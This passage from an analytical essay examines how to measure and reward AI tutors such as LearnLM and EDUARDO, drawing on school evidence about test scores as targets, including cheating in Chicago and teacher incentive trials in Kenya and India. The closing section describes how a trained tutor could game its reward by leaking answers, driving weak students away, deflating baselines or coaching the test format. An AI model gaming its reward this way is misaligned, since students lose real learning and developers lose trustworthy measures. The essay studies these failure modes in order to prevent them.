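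The second try resembles TutorRL's post-test and hardly distinguishes LearnLM from the human tutors, because nearly everyone passed. The next unit is a harder test. It covers a new topic that builds on the last one, and students answer its first question before getting any help with it. Here LearnLM led by 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4, and the researchers put the probability that it was better at 93.6%. That is encouraging, but the data are also compatible with no difference.

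The study compared expert tutors who had LearnLM's drafts with expert tutors who didn't, so it can't show how well LearnLM would teach alone. Supervisors sent 74.4% of the drafts unchanged. They most commonly changed the rest to keep the conversation moving, often because the draft asked another question after the student had found the answer. Without a supervisor, some of those students might have given up.

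Some tutors said they had picked up new ways of asking questions from LearnLM. If they used these in their own sessions, the trial would underestimate how much the drafts helped.

Missing answers could have had the opposite effect. The next-unit measure includes only students who continued on the same day, which happened after 70% of the LearnLM sessions and 75% of the human ones. If 20 more LearnLM sessions had led to an answer, the two shares would be about equal. If all 20 answers had been wrong, LearnLM's unadjusted success rate would have fallen from 66.8% to 62.9%, compared with 61.7% for human tutors. Assuming that all 20 would be wrong is extreme, but it shows that a fairly small difference in who continues could remove most of LearnLM's lead.

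Because of the same-day limit, the trial also didn't measure retention, although its report describes the result as evidence of more "durable" understanding. A student who could answer the next question that day may have forgotten the method by the following week.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Researchers usually plan a trial so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. If two tutors have true success rates of p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers needed for each tutor is about

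(1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With rates of 66.2% and 60.7%, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.462 / 0.055², or about 1,200 answers per tutor. The LearnLM trial had 328 and 376 answers. If the true difference were 5.5 points, a trial of that size would have about a one in three chance of finding a significant result.

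The 1,200 answers have to be independent, but answers from the same student tend to be similar. If each student has only one of the two tutors, researchers have to multiply the number by

1 + (answers per student − 1) × share of the variation that lies between students

In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025) studied training lessons for college-student tutors and found that 26.9% of the variation in post-test scores came from differences between learners. With that share and ten answers per student, the multiplier is 3.4, so each AI tutor would need about 4,100 answers from 410 students. The share is probably lower for single answers, which are noisier than test scores. If it were 10%, each AI tutor would need about 2,300 answers.

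The LearnLM trial mostly avoided this problem when comparing LearnLM with human tutors, because the same students had both kinds of session. However, that design can't show what happens to a student who has LearnLM for a whole year. It also doesn't solve the problem for the comparison between LearnLM and written hints, where different students received each kind of support. The analysis adjusts for each student's earlier performance but doesn't otherwise allow for similar answers from the same student, so the reported near certainty that LearnLM beat the hints on the next unit is probably too strong.

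Training an AI tutor takes far more lessons than comparing two tutors. The UK trial produced 971 tutoring sessions in seven weeks. At that rate, the 80,000 lessons in one pass through TutorRL's training problems would take 11 years, even with no breaks for school holidays.

Real students' test results could more realistically help developers choose between a few versions of a tutor. To detect a 5.5-point difference between two versions, developers would need about 2,400 answers, which would take about 24 weeks to collect at the trial's rate. With a hundred times as many students, it would take about two days. However, as the tutor improved, the differences between versions would probably shrink and take many more answers to detect.

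### Scores that arrive months later

These calculations use an answer given on the same day. An exam at the end of a course measures something closer to what students and schools want, but it gives only one result for months of teaching.

In Taipei, students typically did 15 problems in each of ten modules, so the algorithm chose about 150 problems for each student. If every choice contributed equally to the exam gain of 0.15 standard deviations, each added 0.001 standard deviations. To detect an effect that small by varying a single choice, researchers would need almost 16 million students for each option.

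Learning algorithms get around this by looking for a rule that applies to many choices, such as moving to harder problems after two quick successes. Exam results can then show whether students do better under the rule as a whole. That question is much easier to answer, but the Taipei trial still took five months to test one rule, and the confidence interval almost reached zero.

Adak and colleagues describe another way to estimate what one turn contributed, which is to continue the lesson several times from that point. If most continuations after a hint end well, the hint gets credit. This works only with simulated students, because a real student can't go back to an earlier turn.

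Developers could also reward an earlier measure (a "surrogate" in statistics) that predicts exam scores. Using past students' quiz answers and exam scores, they would fit a formula that predicts the scores from the answers. Applying it to new students' quiz answers would give predicted exam scores within days. These predictions can also be less noisy than actual exam scores because they leave out influences unrelated to the quizzes.

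A surrogate works only if the tutor affects exam results through the things the surrogate measures, and if the relationship between the surrogate and exam results stays the same with the new tutor. The Turkish experiment shows how a surrogate can fail. Among students who practice alone, better practice scores presumably go with better exam scores, so a formula fitted to those students would have predicted excellent exam results for the GPT Base group. That group did worse than students with no assistant. The formula would have been wrong because a correct practice answer given with the chatbot's help didn't indicate as much learning as one a student reached alone.

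Taking the tutor away during the quiz would prevent that failure, so an answer in Eedi's next unit should be a better surrogate than a second try right after the chat. But even unassisted results can mislead. Calculus scores at the Air Force Academy were a misleading guide to professors' effects on students' performance in later courses.

A developer could guard against this by following a random sample of students until they take the later exam. If the tutor raised the surrogate but not the exam scores in that sample, the developer would have to fit a new formula or choose a different surrogate. These checks would need far fewer exam results than training on the exam directly, but each would still take months.

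### Students who leave and students who choose

Researchers lose more students the longer they wait for a result. Of the 1,047 students who took part in the Taipei program, 770 were in the final analysis. The rest had dropped out, were suspected of cheating or weren't comparable for other reasons. The researchers found no significant difference in these losses between the two groups, which makes it less likely that dropout explains the result.

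Dropout is more dangerous when test results are also used to reward the tutor. Suppose 100 students would average 60 points on an exam, and the ten weakest would average 30. If the tutor discourages those ten so much that they leave, the remaining 90 average 63.3, and the tutor is rewarded with 3.3 extra points for driving away the students who most needed help.

Counting a missing score as zero would remove that incentive, but it would also penalize the tutor when a student's family moves away. A less drastic option is to record no gain for a student who leaves. Training could still favor tutors that drive away students who are likely to get worse, but it would no longer reward a tutor for losing students who would have improved.

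Students also decide for themselves whether to use AI help. Thomas and colleagues studied 885 college students who took short lessons on how to tutor. Some could ask GPT-3.5 for feedback on a written answer. Learners whose behavior suggested they were likely to ask scored higher on the post-test, so simply comparing those who asked with those who didn't would partly measure differences between the learners. After adjusting for this, the researchers found significant benefits of 0.28 and 0.33 standard deviations in two of the seven lessons.

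In one lesson, about reacting to students' errors, learners who used the feedback averaged 64% on the post-test, those who had the option but didn't use it averaged 56%, and those who never had the option averaged 73%. Comparing only the first two groups would be misleading, since it makes feedback seem helpful even though both groups scored well below the third. The averages don't show that the option was harmful either, because for some lessons the platform offered feedback to everyone for a time, so the groups may have differed from the start.

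Most of the data that AI companies already have are of this kind. People decide when to open a tutoring mode, how long to stay and whether to try another problem. Training a model on their later success would reward it for the habits of its keenest users. Companies can avoid much of this problem by randomly assigning users to different versions of a tutor, as in the UK trial, but users still have to use the tutor. Adak and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Oreopoulos and Low in which long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, didn't automatically lead to much tutoring.

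### What developers can measure

Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its general Gemini models, and the trial report recommends Gemini 2.5 Pro for building something similar. The students in the trial used an earlier version, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. That version was already complete, so the students' answers tested LearnLM without training it. The results may not apply to the newer models, especially when no teacher checks their messages.

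OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude also have modes for studying. Learning is harder to measure on a general chatbot than on Eedi, because a user can close the chat as soon as the explanation seems clear. On Eedi, the next question was part of the schoolwork, and after 73% of the tutoring sessions the student answered a question in the next unit that day. On the Dutch platform, where students chose whether to continue, they did exercises after only about one in five conversations.

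A developer of a general chatbot could ask some users to try a new problem a few days after a lesson. Many would ignore the request, and those who had enjoyed the lesson might be more likely to respond. The developer would have to compare response rates as well as answers, because a tutor that pleased its weaker students might get more of them to respond, lowering its average score.

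## Evidence from schools on test scores as targets

Many schools, unlike the researchers in the AI trials, have rewarded or punished teachers for their students' test scores. Their experience gives direct evidence of what people do when a test result becomes the goal.

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Under this principle, now known as Campbell's law, the number becomes less accurate and the activity it measures gets worse.

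In one of Campbell's examples, a program in Texarkana, in the southern United States, schools paid private contractors according to how much struggling students' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, and defended this by saying the agreed goal was to raise scores on that one test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable when teachers aimed at general competence, but not when the scores became the aim.

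### Altered answers in Chicago

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt searched for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools. They had every answer students in grades 3 to 7 gave on a yearly multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics from 1993 to 2000. School staff could change answers because they tidied the answer sheets before sending them off, for example by darkening faint marks.

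Cheating should leave two signs. A class's scores should jump in one year and then rise very little, or fall, in the next. The answers should also show unusual patterns, such as many students in a weak class giving the same correct answers to several hard questions in a row.

Odd answers or a sudden jump and fall in scores can each occur by chance, and in most classrooms the two signs were almost unrelated. But among the classrooms with the oddest answers, the share with a sudden jump and fall in scores rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt estimated how many classrooms would have shown both signs without cheating, and treated the excess as cheating. They concluded that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year.

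The true figure is probably higher. When the researchers altered three answers for a quarter of the students in a class, their method detected the change only 4% of the time. Even with six answers altered for half the class, it detected the change less than 60% of the time.

In 2002 the school district let them check their suspicions by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the yearly test, under conditions that ruled out cheating. The table shows gains since the previous spring, in points on the test's standard scale.

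| Classrooms | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Mathematics, first test | Mathematics, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Odd answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains without odd answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

On the retest, the first group lost most of its excess gain, while the third group, which apparently had good teachers, kept nearly all of its gain. In the second group, cheating on the first test had raised poor results close to the district's average gains of 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in mathematics, so a check for suspiciously high scores would have missed it. Anyone who monitors a reward could miss cheating in the same way.

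Cheating also increased when the stakes rose. From 1996 the district put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached the national norm in reading, and later it made some low-scoring students repeat a grade. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the rate of detected cheating on each test by 0.43 percentage points and the grade-repetition policy raised it by 0.65, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. Classrooms with average or better students showed no increase.

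A false score can also harm the student. *Do the Cheated Ever Prosper?* reports some evidence that students whose test scores were altered in middle school were more likely than similar students to drop out of high school.

### Prizes for Kenyan teachers

Even without cheating, teachers can raise scores in ways that add little to learning. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a randomized trial in 100 Kenyan primary schools. For two years, a Dutch charity offered teachers in half of the schools prizes such as a suit or a tea set, worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary. The prizes went to teachers at the schools with the highest average exam scores or the largest improvements.

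The charity counted every student enrolled at the start, so that schools wouldn't keep weak students away from the exam. In most subjects, absent students received 15 out of 100, probably less than they would have earned by guessing.

By the second year, schools in the program scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the prize formula. But about two-thirds of this advantage came from getting more students to take the exam, which raised a school's average even if those students had learned nothing and guessed. Participation rose by 7 percentage points, while the dropout rate hardly changed.

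Scores on the rewarded exam rose by about 0.14 standard deviations. The charity also gave students a separate exam, which had no link to the prizes and mostly required written answers. The estimated effect on that exam was −0.02, with a 95% interval from about −0.14 to 0.11. This suggests narrow coaching but doesn't establish it, because the difference between the two exams could be due to chance.

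Teachers' behavior supports the same interpretation. Schools in the program held more exam preparation sessions, but teachers were still absent about as often and set no more homework. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework, but students' reports did not confirm this.

In the preparation sessions, teachers told students not to leave multiple-choice questions blank. On the harder part of the separate English exam, students in the program did 3.6 percentage points better on multiple-choice questions, but only 2.2 points better on questions that required written answers.

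After the prizes ended, the advantage on the formula fell to 0.03. Much of the earlier advantage had come from participation, which returned to normal, so the drop doesn't mean that students forgot what they had learned. The estimated advantage in exam scores was still 0.08 to 0.09, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether students had kept all of their gain or none of it.

### Bonuses for Indian teachers

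A similar experiment in India had much better results. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) studied 300 rural primary schools in Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher's bonus depended on how much that teacher's own students improved in mathematics and language. In another 100, it depended on how much the whole school improved. The other 100 schools had no bonuses.

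In the first year, teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point of average improvement above 5 points. An improvement of 12 points would earn a teacher 3,500 rupees, compared with a typical monthly salary of about 8,000. Actual bonuses averaged around 3% of a year's pay.

After two years, students in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead in two subjects that did not count toward the bonus, by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies. The researchers found that better mathematics and language skills accounted for the gains in those two.

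Drilling doesn't explain the results well. About 30% of the questions were conceptual, which means they tested a skill in an unfamiliar way, and students improved on both these and the textbook-style questions. The estimated gains were essentially the same on questions that had never appeared on an earlier test.

The benefits kept growing under the individual bonuses. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) reports that students who spent all five years of primary school under these bonuses were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language. The bonuses were in place throughout, so these figures don't show what students retained once teachers no longer had the incentive.

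### Giving students a different test

In India, science and social studies provided an independent check. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) used a more direct one, a second test of the same subject. They studied a large, poor American school district where teachers were under pressure to raise scores. The district had replaced one commercial test with another after 1986, and in 1990 the researchers gave the old test again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

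The tests reported scores in school years and months, with 3.7 being the national average for a third-grader tested in the spring. In mathematics, the typical school scored 4.25 on the old test in 1986, dropped to 3.7 when the new test was introduced, and rose to 4.3 by 1990. But on the old test in 1990, the typical school scored only 3.7 by up-to-date norms, about six months lower than on the new test. Scores had risen more than students' mastery of the subject, which is called score inflation.

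Students might have tried less hard on a test that didn't count. To check this, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of the district's current test, with different questions of the same kind. The median student was at the 78th percentile in mathematics on both versions, so low effort is an unlikely explanation.

The parallel form also shows how easily a check can miss score inflation. Students scored just as high on new questions written to the same plan, but not on a test with a different plan. Some teaching of specific questions could still have gone unnoticed, because students had recently practiced on the official version. EDUARDO's near-transfer problems are close variants of the lesson's problem, so they are more like a parallel form than an independent test.

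The evidence is weaker in reading, where the typical school did about equally well on both tests in 1990. *Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that the wider case for score inflation rests on little evidence, including this study, which identifies neither the district nor the tests. The objection is fair because nobody outside the project can repeat the comparison. Koretz and colleagues had promised anonymity because districts feared the political consequences. Glewwe and colleagues cite a later study by Koretz that found a similar pattern in Kentucky, where scores rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the rewarded test and much less on another.

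### Why the results differ

Muralidharan and Sundararaman explain the risk with a model in which a teacher divides time between teaching and coaching for the test. Leaving out chance, the model is

learning = f₁ × teaching + f₂ × coaching

score = g₁ × teaching + g₂ × coaching

Suppose an hour of teaching adds 1 point to both learning and the score, while an hour of coaching adds 0.2 to learning and 1.5 to the score. If a bonus persuades a teacher who teaches for ten hours to spend six of them coaching, the score rises from 10 to 13 but learning falls from 10 to 5.2. If the bonus persuades a teacher who teaches for only three hours to teach for four and coach for another four, the score rises from 3 to 10 and learning from 3 to 4.8.

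Rewards can therefore help when teachers are doing little, even if they encourage some coaching. In India, a quarter of teachers were absent on any given day, and fewer than half were teaching. The bonuses didn't improve attendance, but the researchers conclude that teachers taught more and better when they were present. That conclusion rests partly on interviews, and interviews were unreliable in Kenya.

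Low effort can't be the whole explanation, because Kenyan teachers were absent about 20% of the time and the prizes had much less effect there. The design of the tests may also have mattered. Kenya's rewarded exams were almost entirely multiple choice and closely followed the format of the national leaving exam. In India, most questions weren't multiple choice and few were repeated from earlier tests, so teachers had less to gain from teaching test-taking tricks or the answers to old questions.

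The rewards also differed between Kenya and India. Kenyan teachers were rewarded only if their whole school ranked near the top. Indian teachers with individual bonuses were paid for each further point of improvement by their own students. After two years, the gain in India was 0.28 standard deviations with individual bonuses and 0.15 with school-wide ones, though this difference was only marginally significant. No experiment changed the test and the incentive separately, so we can't tell whether the test or the incentive contributed more to India's success.

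The choice of test probably matters more for a language model trained as a tutor than for a human teacher. Attendance isn't a problem for a model, so a reward can help only by changing how it teaches. If coaching students for the test raises the reward, training will make the teaching worse.

Independent tests reveal score inflation but don't prevent it. A cheaper way to detect it is to include audit questions, designed for this purpose, in the rewarded test. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports three trials of this method on mathematics tests where researchers had already documented inflation. The audit questions often worked as expected, even though biases in the trials made inflation harder to detect.

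### Five routes to a higher score

Each of the main ways in which schools can raise scores without a matching rise in learning has some counterpart in a trained tutor.

| Route | Counterpart in a tutor | Can the training environment close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying answers | Answer leakage | Mostly |
| Choosing easy students | Driving weak students away | Yes with simulated students, mostly with real ones |
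| Lowering the baseline | Letting scores fall so they can rise again | Yes |
| Coaching the format | Teaching tricks for the test's question types | Only partly |
| Dropping what is untested | Never asking the student to work alone | Only by testing it |

A tutor can't alter the answer sheet if a separate program gives and marks the test, but the tutor can still tell the student what to write, as the Texarkana contractors did. This helps much less when the student is tested on a new problem and can't see what the tutor said, though EDUARDO's tutors still needed reward gates to discourage them from giving away answers.

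A simulated student can't leave, and the developer decides which students the tutor gets. The Indian program had a useful rule for real students, who can leave. It counted a missing student as a fall of 5 points and never counted a tested student as a larger fall, so teachers never gained by losing a student, even one likely to do badly. A developer could use the same rule for students who stop using a tutor.

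Campbell mentioned rumors that some programs gave the pre-test in a way that kept scores low. In India, students took the first tests before their schools knew about the bonuses. A developer can likewise give the pre-test before the tutor is involved, but a series of lessons needs more care because one lesson's post-test may become the next lesson's pre-test.

The normalized learning gain that Macina and colleagues use would be easy to game in such a series, because it enlarges gains but not losses. If a student's score falls from 80% to 60%, the tutor loses 0.20. If the score then returns to 80%, the formula divides the gain by the 0.40 the student could have gained, so the tutor earns 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50. The tutor is 0.30 ahead, although the student's score is back where it started. EDUARDO avoids this by resetting its student after each problem. The Indian program used the higher of the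 two earlier scores as the next baseline. Under that rule, the tutor would earn nothing for the recovery and would end with a loss of 0.20.

Coaching users on the test's format is harder to prevent, because any test that a developer can generate thousands of times will have patterns. Mixing multiple-choice questions, written answers and explanations would make each trick less useful. The parallel form in Koretz and colleagues' study suggests that changing only the numbers in the questions would not be enough.

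No test can cover everything. EDUARDO's reward left out support fading, for example, and even a test that included it would miss something else. An independent test kept out of the reward could show what the tutor had neglected. But if developers kept choosing the version of the tutor that scored highest on that test, it would become a target too, and they would need a new one.
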